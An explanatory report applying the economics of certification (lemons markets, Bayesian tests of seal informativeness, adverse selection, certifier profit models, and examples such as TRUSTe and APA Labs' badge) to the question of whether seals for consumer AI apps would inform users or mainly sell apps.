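# Would seals of approval for AI apps inform users or mainly sell the apps? Evidence from earlier consumer certification

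## What a seal of approval is and when it tells a buyer something

A seal of approval is a mark that a seller shows consumers to indicate that a product met a stated standard. In 1894 American fire insurers founded a bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported on their safety, according to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research. Several organisations now sell or award seals for consumer AI apps, including general chatbots, AI companions and mental-health tools.

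Suppose someone who sleeps badly and worries a lot is looking for a chatbot to talk to and finds one with a gold badge from APA Labs, a unit of the American Psychological Association's companion organisation. The developer paid a fee to take part, according to APA Labs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ's)*, and APA Labs' *Criteria* include a disclaimer that the badge does not guarantee effectiveness. The badge is still presumably informative if a bad app is less likely than a good one to get it. How informative it is depends on how often good and bad apps each get the badge, and the badge doesn't show those rates.

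### The parties, and some marks that resemble seals

Any seal involves four parties. The standard-setter writes the requirements, and the certifier assesses products against them and grants or refuses the seal. The applicant is the company that asks for a seal on its product. The buyer sees the seal and decides whether to get the product. Buyers here include users of free apps, who give attention or data instead of money. One organisation often fills two of these roles. APA Labs, for example, both sets the criteria and awards the badge.

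*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserves "certification" for a statement by a body independent of both the maker and the user. A NIST slide defines this independent third party narrowly, as one with no interest in the sale, and adds that it does have a financial interest in the assessment. In an applicant-pays scheme, the certifier draws its income from the companies it assesses, so those companies are its customers.

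Several other marks look like seals, but a buyer can draw different conclusions from them. A rating places a product on a scale, and some raters don't need the seller's permission. Dranove and Jin mention *U.S. News*, which can rank colleges from public information. A bad product then gets a bad rating, whereas an app without a seal may have failed its assessment or its developer may never have applied, and the user cannot tell which. A self-declaration is the seller's own statement that the product conforms. Carnahan and Phelps consider it suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where the authorities can use penalties and recalls.

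The developer of a weak app can choose not to apply for a voluntary seal. Warning labels are usually required by law, so they appear even on products whose makers would rather not disclose the risks. Compulsory nutrition labels have some of the same effect. Dranove and Jin cite a study by Mathios of American salad dressings, which found that many producers of the fattier kinds left out the fat content until a law required it. The fattiest dressings then lost sales.

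A management-system certificate covers a company, not a product, so it is probably the mark that an AI user will most easily mistake for a seal. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers the policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation manages its AI work. In its rules for the auditors who check this, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) points to separate standards for marks on AI products. Anthropic (2025), the maker of the chatbot Claude, announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified its management system under ISO/IEC 42001. A reader can conclude from this that Anthropic has procedures for finding and reducing risks, but can conclude very little about how Claude will answer a particular person in distress. ISO (2003) told holders of certificates for its older quality and environmental standards to keep the certification marks off products and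 packaging, since customers would take them for product guarantees.

### Qualities that users cannot check for themselves

A seal is useful only where buyers cannot easily judge a product themselves. Buyers can see the quality of some goods before purchase and discover the quality of others in use, but they cannot judge the quality of credence goods even after using them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), who credit Darby and Karni's 1973 work, describe markets in which customers often cannot verify afterwards what kind of service they received and paid for. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, emphasize that an expert who diagnoses what the customer needs can also use that knowledge to defraud the customer. For AI apps, the buyer's inability to judge quality matters more than the seller's ability to exploit a diagnosis.

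A user sees an app's price at once and notices within a day whether its replies are slow or dull. Privacy is harder to judge, because a conversation that the developer passes to an advertiser looks to the user exactly like one that the developer deletes. If junk mail follows, the user can rarely trace it to one app among dozens, but an outsider with the right tools sometimes can. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes how the web-safety firm SiteAdvisor gave every web form it found its own single-use email address and counted the messages that came back.

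Crisis handling is hard for buyers to judge for a different reason. Most users never test it, and those who do are in a poor position to judge the response. One good reply to a desperate message is also weak evidence that the next reply will be good. Manipulation is hard to notice because an app that manipulates well leaves its user content. Someone who spends two hours a night with an AI companion may have found good company, or may be responding to a design that makes it hard to leave, and the two can feel much the same.

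The usual remedies are weak against these problems. Dranove and Jin point out that experience and word of mouth help little when buyers cannot connect a bad outcome to a defect, and that warranties are uncommon for professional services because customers have trouble judging the quality even afterwards. App store ratings probably measure charm and reliability fairly well but privacy hardly at all. An expert certifier could therefore supply information that buyers lack. But users who cannot tell a sound app from an unsound one also cannot tell from experience whether apps with seals are any better, so they have to trust the certifier too.

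### The test of an informative seal

In this report, an app is sound if it has the quality the seal claims, whether or not it carries the seal. A seal is informative if seeing it should raise a rational buyer's confidence that the app is sound. Edelman worked out when this happens for the "trust" seals that websites display, and the same argument applies unchanged to apps.

Write P(sound) for the buyer's confidence before seeing the seal and P(sound | seal) for the confidence afterwards, where the bar means "given". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

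P(sound | seal) = P(seal | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(seal)

Every app with a seal is either sound or unsound, so:

P(seal) = P(seal | sound) × P(sound) + P(seal | unsound) × P(unsound)

The seal raises confidence when P(sound | seal) is greater than P(sound). By the first formula, that happens when P(seal | sound) is greater than P(seal). Now put the second formula in place of P(seal) and subtract P(seal | sound) × P(sound) from both sides. Because 1 − P(sound) is the same as P(unsound), what remains is:

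P(seal | sound) × P(unsound) > P(seal | unsound) × P(unsound)

As long as some apps are unsound, both sides can be divided by P(unsound), and the condition becomes:

**P(seal | sound) > P(seal | unsound)**

A seal helps a buyer choose a sound app only if sound apps carry it at a higher rate than unsound apps do. It is not enough for most apps with the seal to be sound. In a hypothetical market where 800 of 1,000 apps are sound, a user who picks at random already has an 80% chance of getting a sound one, so the seal is informative only if more than 80% of the apps that carry it are sound.

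| Sound apps with the seal | Unsound apps with the seal | Chance that a sealed app is sound | Chance that an unsealed app is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 of 800 (80%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 640/680 = 94% | 160/320 = 50% |
| 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400/500 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% |
| 240 of 800 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240/360 = 67% | 560/640 = 88% |

If 80% of sound apps and 20% of unsound ones carry the seal, its presence raises the chance that an app is sound from 80% to 94%, and its absence lowers that chance to 50%. If the two rates are equal, the user learns nothing from the seal, though the certifier could truthfully advertise that four out of five apps with its seal are sound. If 30% of sound apps and 60% of unsound ones carry it, the user does better to choose an app without the seal, even though two thirds of the apps with it are sound.

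How much a seal should raise a buyer's confidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which sound and unsound apps carry it. In this market, the odds that an app is sound start at 4 to 1. If sound apps carry the seal four times as often as unsound ones, the seal multiplies those odds by four, to 16 to 1, which is the 94% in the table. In a worse market, where only 200 apps in 1,000 are sound, the same seal raises the chance that an app is sound from 20% to 50%. That is a large gain in information, but half the apps with the seal are still unsound, so an informative seal doesn't assure a buyer that an app is safe.

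When a scheme is new and few apps carry its seal, a missing seal gives users little reason to avoid an app. If 5% of the 800 sound apps and 1% of the 200 unsound ones have the seal, an app with it has a 95% chance of being sound. An app without it has a 79% chance, close to the 80% for all 1,000 apps.

A seal can inform a buyer only about the quality it claims to certify. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element. A buyer would be wrong to conclude from that standard that the pot is electrically safe. A user who takes a privacy seal as a promise about crisis handling makes the same mistake, though the certifier may have done nothing wrong.

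### Who asks for the seal

An app carries a seal because its developer applied and the certifier approved it. Each rate in the test is therefore the share of apps whose developers apply multiplied by the share of those apps that pass. A certifier has far more control over which apps pass than over which developers apply.

This can lead to adverse selection, which here means that unsound products seek and get a seal more often than sound ones. Economists know the pattern from insurance and pensions. Edelman cites evidence that people who buy annuities, which pay an income until death, live longer than people who do not, so the most expensive customers for the seller are also the most eager to buy. Something similar could happen with seals. Dranove and Jin suggest that firms with a good reputation may skip certification because they do not need it, whereas an unknown app with something to hide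 has much to gain from the seal's reputation.

Even with a competent assessment, a seal can mislead buyers if unsound apps are more likely to apply than sound ones, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose a certifier passes every sound applicant and rejects a quarter of the unsound ones. If 30% of sound apps apply and 80% of unsound apps do, the seal ends up on 30% of the sound apps and 60% of the unsound ones, which is the worst case in the table. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether a seal is informative, because even a certifier that rejects nobody can issue an informative seal if the paperwork or the prospect of inspection keeps most unsound apps from applying.

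Researchers can check a real seal without knowing who applied for it, by comparing products with and without the seal. A yes-or-no seal meets the condition above exactly when sealed products are sound more often than unsealed ones. Edelman used SiteAdvisor's data to make this comparison and found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it.

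### Sorting, improvement, and sales without either

A seal can benefit users in two ways. It can help them tell sound products from unsound ones (the sorting effect, which the Bayes test measures), and it can lead applicants to fix their products (the improvement effect). Research on public disclosure, which is similar to a seal, shows that either effect can occur largely without the other. Dranove and Jin report a study by Hastings and Weinstein of parents who received official information about school quality. Those who moved their children chose schools that scored half a standard deviation higher than the ones they left, a sorting benefit that doesn't require any school to improve. Dranove and Jin also report Bennear and Olmstead's work on drinking water in Massachusetts, where larger utilities that had to mail quality reports to their customers cut their violations by 30 to 44%. Households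 can seldom choose another water supplier, so hardly any of that reduction can have come from sorting.

In the invented market, if the developers of 100 unsound apps repaired them in order to pass, 900 of the 1,000 would be sound, and even a user who ignored the seal would have a 90% chance of choosing a sound app instead of 80%. If every developer of an unsound app did so, the seal would no longer help users tell sound apps from unsound ones, because all of them would be sound. APA Labs' managing director, Tanya Carlson, described something similar in an interview with Spichak (2026), *Evaluating the Evidence Base for New Mental Health Tech With APA Labs*. As far as Carlson knew, no applicant had ultimately missed a badge, because companies had closed the gaps that the evaluation found. If no applicant is refused, the badge can't distinguish better applicants from worse ones. How much the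 apps improve depends on how serious the gaps were and how much of the app the criteria cover. Lu's study of American nursing homes, which Dranove and Jin also review, gives reason for caution about limited criteria, since quality there fell on the measures that the public scheme left out and did not rise significantly on the ones it reported.

A seal can also raise sales without separating sound apps from unsound ones or making any app better. In the earlier market, half of the sound apps and half of the unsound ones carry the seal, and we assume no developer changed any code to get it. If users install an app only when they are at least 90% sure it is sound, an 80% chance is too low for them to install any. But if they believe the seal works as well as the one in the table's first row, they think each sealed app is 94% likely to be sound and start installing. Sales rise, even though one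 in five sealed apps is unsound and users expect only about one in seventeen to be.

Developers could get good evidence that a seal increases registrations. Edelman points out that a site can show the seal to a random group of visitors and compare their registrations with those of other visitors. Such a trial measures what visitors believe about the seal, and the result would be the same whether or not that belief was true. Edelman argues that a worthless seal can survive as long as enough users are naive or slow to learn. Otherwise, users would stop trusting it and developers would stop paying for it. Users have few chances to learn with credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use.

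### Three positions on seals for AI apps

Some people think seals inform users because certifiers can inspect what users cannot. They expect sound apps to carry seals more often, and other developers to fix their products to qualify. Guillermo Corea of the American Psychological Association expressed this hope in Healthcare Innovation's *APA Labs Badge Program to Assess Digital Mental Health Tools*, saying that the badge "helps the public make informed choices". Sceptics think seals mainly sell apps, because certifiers depend on applicants' fees and weak apps gain the most from the trust a seal brings. They can point to the APA Labs sign-up page, which offers developers a way to "boost credibility, and increase visibility in a crowded market". Others think the same seal could either inform or mainly sell, depending on who pays the certifier and who bears the loss when an unsound app is approved.

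## The case that seals would inform users of AI apps

People who expect seals to inform users think the market for AI apps lacks a trusted judge, and that developers of sound apps would willingly pay for one. The economic reasoning behind this view is more than fifty years old. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps towards a robust AI*, an article about a proposal for AI certification, compares AI with restaurants, lightbulbs and cars, which people trust every day. NTIA, a US government agency, similarly suggested in *Market Development* (2024) that a market for trustworthy AI could gain traction if public or private bodies could grade or certify AI systems.

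### How sound apps can disappear from a market

In a 1970 article on "lemons", American slang for cars with hidden faults, George Akerlof explained how sellers of good products can lose out when buyers cannot recognise quality. Suppose half the apps are sound, each worth 10 to a buyer and costing 7 to supply, and the other half are unsound, each worth 2 and costing 1. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 6, the average of 10 and 2. That doesn't cover the cost of a sound app, so the developers of sound apps leave. Buyers realise that only unsound apps remain and now pay at most 2. Each sound app that disappears takes with it a possible gain of 3, the difference between its value to a buyer and the cost of supplying it.

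The collapse depends on the mix of apps. If at least 62.5% were sound, the average app would be worth 7 or more to buyers, and the sound ones could stay on the market.

Now a certifier enters the market. It charges 1 for each assessment, whether the app passes or fails, and never makes a mistake. A sound app with the seal costs its developer 8 in all and can sell for up to 10, so sound apps return to the market. Society gains 2 per sound app, instead of the 3 it would gain if buyers could see quality for themselves. Developers of unsound apps don't apply, because they would pay the fee and fail.

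Certification can bring sound apps back to the market even if the certifier makes some mistakes. Suppose it passes every sound applicant and a few unsound ones. The seal lets an unsound app sell for up to 10 instead of 2, a gain of up to 8. If the app's chance of passing is below one in eight, the fee of 1 exceeds the expected gain, so its developer doesn't apply. At slightly higher pass rates, every developer of an unsound app applies, and buyers pay less for sealed apps because more of them are unsound. Once the certifier passes more than a third of unsound applicants, a sealed app is worth less than 8 to buyers, and sound apps leave the market again.

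Many AI apps are free, so their developers can't respond to distrust by cutting the price. But distrustful users can install fewer apps or share less with them, which reduces the revenue that would have paid for careful work.

### Why developers should disclose unprompted, and why many don't

In Akerlof's market, sellers of good products suffer because they cannot prove that their products are good. If sellers could prove quality, nearly all of them should disclose it without a law or a campaign. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981. Economists call the process unravelling, and Dranove and Jin explain how it works.

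A buyer might be choosing among three apps worth $10, $6 and $2, whose developers can all prove their apps' quality at no cost. If all three developers stay silent, the buyer pays the average, $6. The developer of the best app can therefore gain $4 by disclosing its quality. Buyers then value the other two apps at $4 on average, so the developer of the middle app can gain $2 by disclosing too. Only the developer of the worst app has no reason to disclose, so buyers can infer from the silence that the app is the worst.

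The main difficulty with AI apps is proving claims about them. Any developer can say on its website that it deletes users' conversations, even if it keeps them all. A certifier could make such a promise verifiable, and by the logic of unravelling, the best apps would then adopt the seal first and progressively worse ones would follow.

How far it would spread is less certain. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, and several don't hold in the market for AI apps. The result requires quality to lie on a single scale, but an app can protect privacy well and handle a crisis badly. It requires developers to know exactly how good their own apps are, and buyers to want the same things and know how quality varies across the market. It also requires disclosure to be free. If proof costs 3 in the example above, the developer of the best app still pays for it, but the developer of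 the middle app would spend 3 to gain 2, so stays silent. Buyers can then no longer assume that a silent developer has the worst app.

Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious of sellers that disclose nothing. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may go on believing their own doctors and hospitals are above average even without any disclosure. A user who is fond of an AI companion may make the same assumption about it.

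Competitors sometimes share a reason not to disclose differences in quality. Dranove and Jin mention cigarette makers, who were reluctant to discuss long-term harm even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the subject could put buyers off all of them. Makers of companion apps could be similarly reluctant to use a seal for apps that don't encourage dependence, because it would alert users to a risk they may not have considered. A developer with a good result today might also hesitate to start publishing results in case the next one is worse. Voluntary seals will therefore probably appear on some of the best apps but be missing from many decent ones.

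### The Digital Trust Council's argument

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI as a whole. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper in July 2026, has an interest in its conclusion. The Council's founder and executive director, Catherine Feldman, is a co-author. According to *Catherine Feldman*, her profile page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she leads an international collaboration to develop certifications for trustworthy AI. An organisation that develops certifications stands to gain if companies and governments decide they need them. The argument could still be right, but the steps that rest on the authors' own judgement deserve a closer look.

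They begin with what they call a trust gap. Companies that spend heavily on safety cannot prove it to outsiders, so buyers discount every company's claims equally and the spending earns no premium. As evidence of distrust, they cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly. They also cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Both surveys are consistent with the lemons story, but neither shows that sound products are leaving the market, and some of the people who distrust AI companies may have judged them correctly.

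The authors argue that voluntary openness leaves users poorly informed because it penalises the companies that practise it. A developer that publishes its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that says little avoids this exposure. This is another of the disclosure costs that stop unravelling. A seal might reduce it, since the certifier could study the weaknesses in private and publish only the verdict.

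The next premise is that companies collect the wrong kind of evidence. The paper distinguishes responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns real-world outcomes that outsiders can verify. According to the paper, most evaluations test a model's outputs before release. They look for harms and seldom measure benefits, so companies tend to treat the minimum standard as the goal.

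The paper checks whether any existing scheme fills the gap by comparing ten governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and a Microsoft toolbox for developers. It rates each "strong", "partial" or "none" on qualities such as independent assurance and market signalling. For market signalling, six scored "none" and three scored "partial". Only the Digital Trust Label, a consumer mark from the Swiss Digital Initiative, scored "strong". None of the ten required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

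That result is less striking than it sounds because the ten instruments were chosen for variety and include intergovernmental principles and a technical benchmark, which weren't designed to help shoppers. The one consumer label in the group did well on market signalling. The comparison supports the claim that governance documents don't help people choose an app. It provides little evidence of how well consumer seals do so, and it doesn't cover APA Labs' badge.

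The paper's discussion of other industries is more hopeful. From medicine it takes the idea of grading evidence, with expert opinion at the bottom and systematic reviews of trials near the top. From LEED, a rating system for green buildings, it takes partial credit. A building can earn one of LEED's four levels without a perfect result in any one area. Similarly, an AI system with good results on safety and transparency but no long-term evidence could get an entry-level certificate. Its developer would then have a reason to aim for a higher level, which could lead to improvements in the app. An overall level is less useful for choosing between apps, because someone who cares mainly about crisis handling can't see whether the app earned credit for it.

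Their third model is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data. No law requires it, but it spread because business customers began to demand an independent report before choosing a supplier. This is good evidence that a voluntary scheme can become hard to avoid, but the pressure came from professional buyers with procurement rules, which individual app users don't have. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that certification may change little if buyers choose by price, convenience or brand, so they want investors, insurers, regulators and large purchasers to make it part of their decisions. For consumer apps, the closest equivalent might be an app store, a school or a health insurer that insists on a seal.

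The authors set five requirements for a good scheme:

1. It should produce standardised results, so that buyers can compare systems.
2. It should assess the deployed product over its whole life, including how real people use it, and not just the underlying model.
3. It should measure benefits as well as risks.
4. An institution with no conflict of interest with the AI industry should carry out the assessment, under public-interest governance and with regular checks on whether different certifiers agree.
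5. It should turn complicated findings into a signal that the market can use.

An applicant-pays certifier will probably find the fourth the hardest to meet.

One objection is that companies can't yet measure all this. The paper responds that leading AI developers already hold test results, monitoring logs, incident records and compliance documents, so the main task is to standardise this material and verify it independently. An entry-level certificate would rely on such evidence, and higher levels would require more. But much of what developers already hold comes from the kind of pre-release model testing that the paper describes as inadequate, so the entry-level seal could rest on evidence that the paper tells buyers not to trust. The response also applies better to large laboratories than to a small company that has built a companion app on someone else's model and may keep few records.

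Another objection is that legislatures, not private certifiers, should set the rules. The authors agree that law has more authority and force, but they think it often moves too slowly for a fast-changing market. In their plan, regulation sets the minimum, technical standards specify it in detail, and certifiers check products against those standards. They point to Connecticut's HB 5222, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026. It creates a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet objectives defined by the state. This answers the objection well for schemes like Connecticut's, but less well for a private seal whose owner writes the criteria.

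### An experiment with a market full of bad AI systems

Even a truthful signal helps only if people can use it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, using an artificial market with 330 online participants. Each participant checked ten skin images for signs of cancer, decided whether to approve ten loan applications, and judged whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. Each time, they could answer themselves or let one of ten simulated AI systems decide. A correct answer earned 30 coins, which the researchers converted into money. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

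The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and whether participants saw only the systems' names (no disclosure) or an accuracy score as well (partial disclosure). Each of the six combinations had 50 participants. A benchmark group of 30 faced nine bad systems with full disclosure. They saw each system's accuracy score and the quality of the data behind it, which together identified the one good system with certainty.

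The accuracy score worked like an imperfect seal. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, so by Bayes' rule a high score tripled the odds that a system was good. The middle columns of this table follow from the experiment's design, and the last column shows what the researchers measured.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Expected correct answers, random system | Expected correct answers, high-scoring system | Measured gain from showing scores, per ten decisions |
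|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 81% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 65% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 25% | 23% | 34% | 8 coins (not statistically significant) |

A gain of 36 coins is a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. People could expect to get about 55% right by themselves. With six bad systems, delegating was worse than that without the score and better with it. With nine bad systems, delegating even to a high-scoring system was worse than relying on one's own judgement.

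Showing the scores didn't significantly change how often people delegated, but it helped them pick better systems when they did. Erlei and colleagues found that participants with scores avoided bad systems almost as well as possible when only three were bad. They chose bad ones 15 percentage points too often when six were bad, and 55 points too often when nine were. Compared with people who faced three bad systems without scores, those who faced six earned 39 coins less per task without scores and 14 less with them, so the scores made up for nearly two thirds of the loss from doubling the number of bad systems.

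Without scores, participants learned little from experience, even though they found out after every decision whether it was correct. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates hardly improved. Users of a companion app get much poorer feedback, which strengthens the case for an outside assessment.

Full disclosure helped far more than the accuracy score alone. Participants in the benchmark group earned about 91 coins more per task than people who faced the same nine bad systems without any scores. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right nine times out of ten. Delegating so little cost them 147 coins on average. The researchers suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment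 didn't separate these explanations. A perfect seal might likewise guide people who already want an app to a sound one without persuading many others to try one. That may matter less for a mental-health chatbot, because someone who doesn't use one doesn't necessarily lose anything.

The researchers made the signals in this experiment true, and participants knew how often a bad system would have a high score. A real certifier would have to discover which apps are sound while some developers try to get unsound ones approved, and buyers would have to guess its error rate. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that real disclosure is costly and varies in credibility. Their results are good evidence that people can use an imperfect signal when they know how imperfect it is. Their review of earlier research finds that well-designed disclosure and certification generally improve buyers' choices and product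 quality, but most of that research concerns products that people can judge after using them.

### When an accurate seal leaves a market worse off

*Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection* (Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that a certifier can do harm even if it never passes a bad product. Buyers in the model cannot tell good products from bad, but the market hasn't collapsed because enough products are good that the common price covers the cost of making them. The market for AI apps may be closer to this one than to Akerlof's, since chatbots already attract plenty of users without seals. Free and perfect information would still raise total welfare in the model, because the good products would go to the people who value them most.

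A costly or imperfect seal also affects the products that don't carry it. Some good producers get the seal and attract the keenest buyers. The average quality of the remaining products falls, and so does the price people will pay for them. Good producers without the seal can then no longer cover their costs, and some or all of them close. Buyers who were content with a reasonable chance of a good product lose that option.

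Suppose, in the model, that half the products are good, and each good one costs 25 to make and is worth between 0 and 100, depending on the buyer. Bad products cost nothing and are worth nothing, and there are half as many products as buyers. A perfect test then raises total welfare only if it costs less than 12.5 per product. Yet every good producer would pay up to 50 for it, since a good product without the seal would earn nothing. A certifier could therefore have plenty of willing customers and still lower total welfare. Even a free test that never passes a bad product lowers welfare if it passes fewer than about 76% of the good ones, because the loss of the other good products outweighs the benefit of better matching.

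These figures depend on a simplifying assumption by Creane and colleagues that good producers only just break even before certification, so even a small fall in price makes some of them stop producing. If good products are cheap enough to make, some good producers can survive without the seal. In the simulations of this case, a free but imperfect test lowers welfare only when production costs are high enough, but a sufficiently expensive test lowers it at every production cost they tried. Supplying an app to one more user usually costs little, which should make a collapse less likely. But a small developer still has to recover the cost of building the app, and a certification fee is a bigger burden for it than for a large competitor.

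The harm also depends on buyers thinking less of products without the seal, and the same suspicion drives unravelling. If users ignore missing seals, sound apps without them can keep their customers, but other developers have little reason to apply. Cheap and accurate assessment could avoid much of this difficulty, because nearly every developer of a sound app could afford the seal and get it.

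## The case that seals would mainly help sell AI apps

Sceptics doubt that a certifier funded by applicants' fees would want to sell an accurate seal, though they can accept that one would help users choose an app. The standard economic version of this argument is in Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), a mathematical model of a certifier that has no competitors and chooses how much of what it learns to reveal. The best-documented real case is TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites.

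### How a certifier can earn more by revealing less

Suppose the quality of apps ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows the quality of its own app, but buyers know only the range. Buyers pay what they expect an app to be worth, so without a certifier every app sells for the average, 1/2. Then a certifier enters the market that can measure quality perfectly at no cost and charges every applicant the same fee, c.

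If the certifier publishes exact scores, an app of quality q sells for q and its developer keeps q − c. Suppose every app above some level x applies. The remaining apps range from 0 to x, so they sell for x/2. A developer exactly at x does equally well either way, which means that x − c = x/2, and so x = 2c. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, derive the same threshold. Since a share 1 − 2c of all apps applies, the certifier's income per app on the market is:

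**c × (1 − 2c)**

The most profitable fee is 1/4. At that fee, the developers of the better half of the apps apply, and the certifier earns 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Now suppose the certifier gives an identical seal to everyone who pays and doesn't publish its measurements. If buyers assume that an app without the seal is worthless, a developer earns nothing without applying but can sell for 1/2, the average value of all the apps with the seal, by applying. Every developer is therefore willing to pay up to 1/2 for the seal, and the certifier can earn four times as much as it could by publishing exact scores.

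Buyers still pay 1/2 for apps worth 1/2 on average, so nobody has fooled them. The certifier's income comes entirely from developers, who used to keep that 1/2 and now pay it to the certifier because buyers would suspect an app without a seal. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) works through a similar case and concludes that the certifier takes value without creating any. It also gives an example in which the buyers' suspicion is correct, because every developer applies for certification except one whose product is certain to be bad.

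No other scheme could earn the certifier more than 1/2 in this example. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that the certifier's profit can't exceed the average value of the products minus what sellers could get without certification, which here is 1/2 minus 0. Lizzeri's general result is slightly milder than the example, because the certifier reveals whether quality is above a minimal standard, which keeps out products that aren't worth trading. Every app in the example is worth something to buyers, so the minimum is zero and everyone passes. If some apps did users more harm than good, the certifier would gain by refusing them, since they would lower the price of all the others. The model therefore gives reason to expect a low bar for AI apps, which could still exclude the very worst products.

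Charging every app the same fee gives the certifier a reason to be vague. Pollrich and Strausz find that a certifier could earn the same 1/2 while publishing exact scores if it charged 0.9 for an app that scores 0.9 and 0.2 for one that scores 0.2. But regulators dislike fees that rise with the score because certifiers could then earn more by inflating scores.

A pass-or-fail badge alone doesn't show that a certifier is exploiting this. Harbaugh and Rasmusen find that even a certifier that only wants to inform the public would often withhold exact scores, because developers of middling products won't pay to publish a middling score. If applying costs 0.4 in the example above, exact scores attract only apps above 0.8. A pass mark at 0.5 attracts every app in the better half, and the average squared error in buyers' estimates is 0.021, compared with 0.043 under exact scores. Exact scores inform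 buyers better than that pass mark only when applying costs less than about 0.31. Among 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five with exact grades or more than a few levels. A profit-seeking certifier differs from a public-spirited one in how high it sets the bar.

### Conditions for that profit

Lizzeri's certifier earns its profit only if buyers are suspicious of products without the seal. If buyers assume those products are average, an uninformative seal adds nothing to the price, and no developer will pay for it.

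Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel (2026), in *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit*, ask how much a certifier can be sure of earning when it can't count on buyers to suspect a seller who shows no report. In their example, a plot of land has a 3/4 chance of being stable enough to build on. It is worth 1 if stable and 0 otherwise, and neither the owner nor the builders know which. An engineer offers an accurate report that the owner can buy in secret and then show or hide. If builders expect the owner to have a report, they assume land offered without one is worthless, so the owner would pay up to 3/4 for the report. If they don't expect one, the land sells for 3/4 without it. A good report then raises the price by only 1/4, and the report comes out good three times in four, so it is worth 3/16 to the owner. The engineer can be sure of a sale only by charging less than 3/16.

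The engineer can guarantee a higher income, about 1/4, by selling two reports on different features of the land. Together, the reports reveal whether the land is stable. Haghpanah and colleagues find that, in general, a certifier that can split its evidence this way gets the largest guaranteed income only by revealing quality fully or almost fully.

This weakens the sceptics' argument for new AI seals. Few apps carry one, so users have little reason to think badly of apps without one, and a developer who pays for an uninformative seal can't expect much in return. That would change if an app store or a health insurer accepted only apps with a seal, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope large institutions will. An app without the seal couldn't be sold through that channel, whatever users thought of it, and the certifier could charge a great deal even if the seal revealed very little. The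 institution could prevent this by checking the seal's criteria before relying on it.

Lizzeri also assumes that sellers know exactly how good their products are. According to *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020), the certifier would earn nothing in the same setting if sellers knew no more than buyers. AI developers are somewhere in between. A developer knows whether it sells conversations to advertisers, but may have only a rough idea of how its chatbot will respond to a suicidal user.

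Celik and Strausz study sellers with this kind of partial knowledge. Their certifier offers several contracts at different prices, and a seller's choice among them reveals what the seller already knows. The certifier makes full use of this but limits tests that would discover something new, even when they cost it nothing. A seller whose product is probably good expects to do well in such a test. If the contract meant for weaker sellers includes an informative test, stronger sellers will want that contract too, and the certifier has to lower the price of the stronger sellers' contract to keep them on it. Sellers of the best products may still get a full test when information is valuable enough. For AI apps, this would mean badges that confirm what developers already know about their data practices and seldom involve new tests of how the chatbot behaves.

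Competition between certifiers might help, since Lizzeri finds that it can lead to full disclosure. If one certifier sells an uninformative seal for nearly 1/2, a rival can offer exact scores for a small fee. The developers of the best apps switch, which lowers the average quality behind the first seal and gives the developers of the next-best apps a reason to leave too. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) notes that the certifiers in Lizzeri's version make no profit. Fazeli instead assumes that two certifiers charge flat fees and can only set pass marks. One then chooses a strict standard and the other the lowest possible, because similar standards would force them to compete on price. Buyers in the model know which seal is strict, but an app store user who sees two unfamiliar badges probably doesn't, and may give the lax one some of the credit that the strict one has earned.

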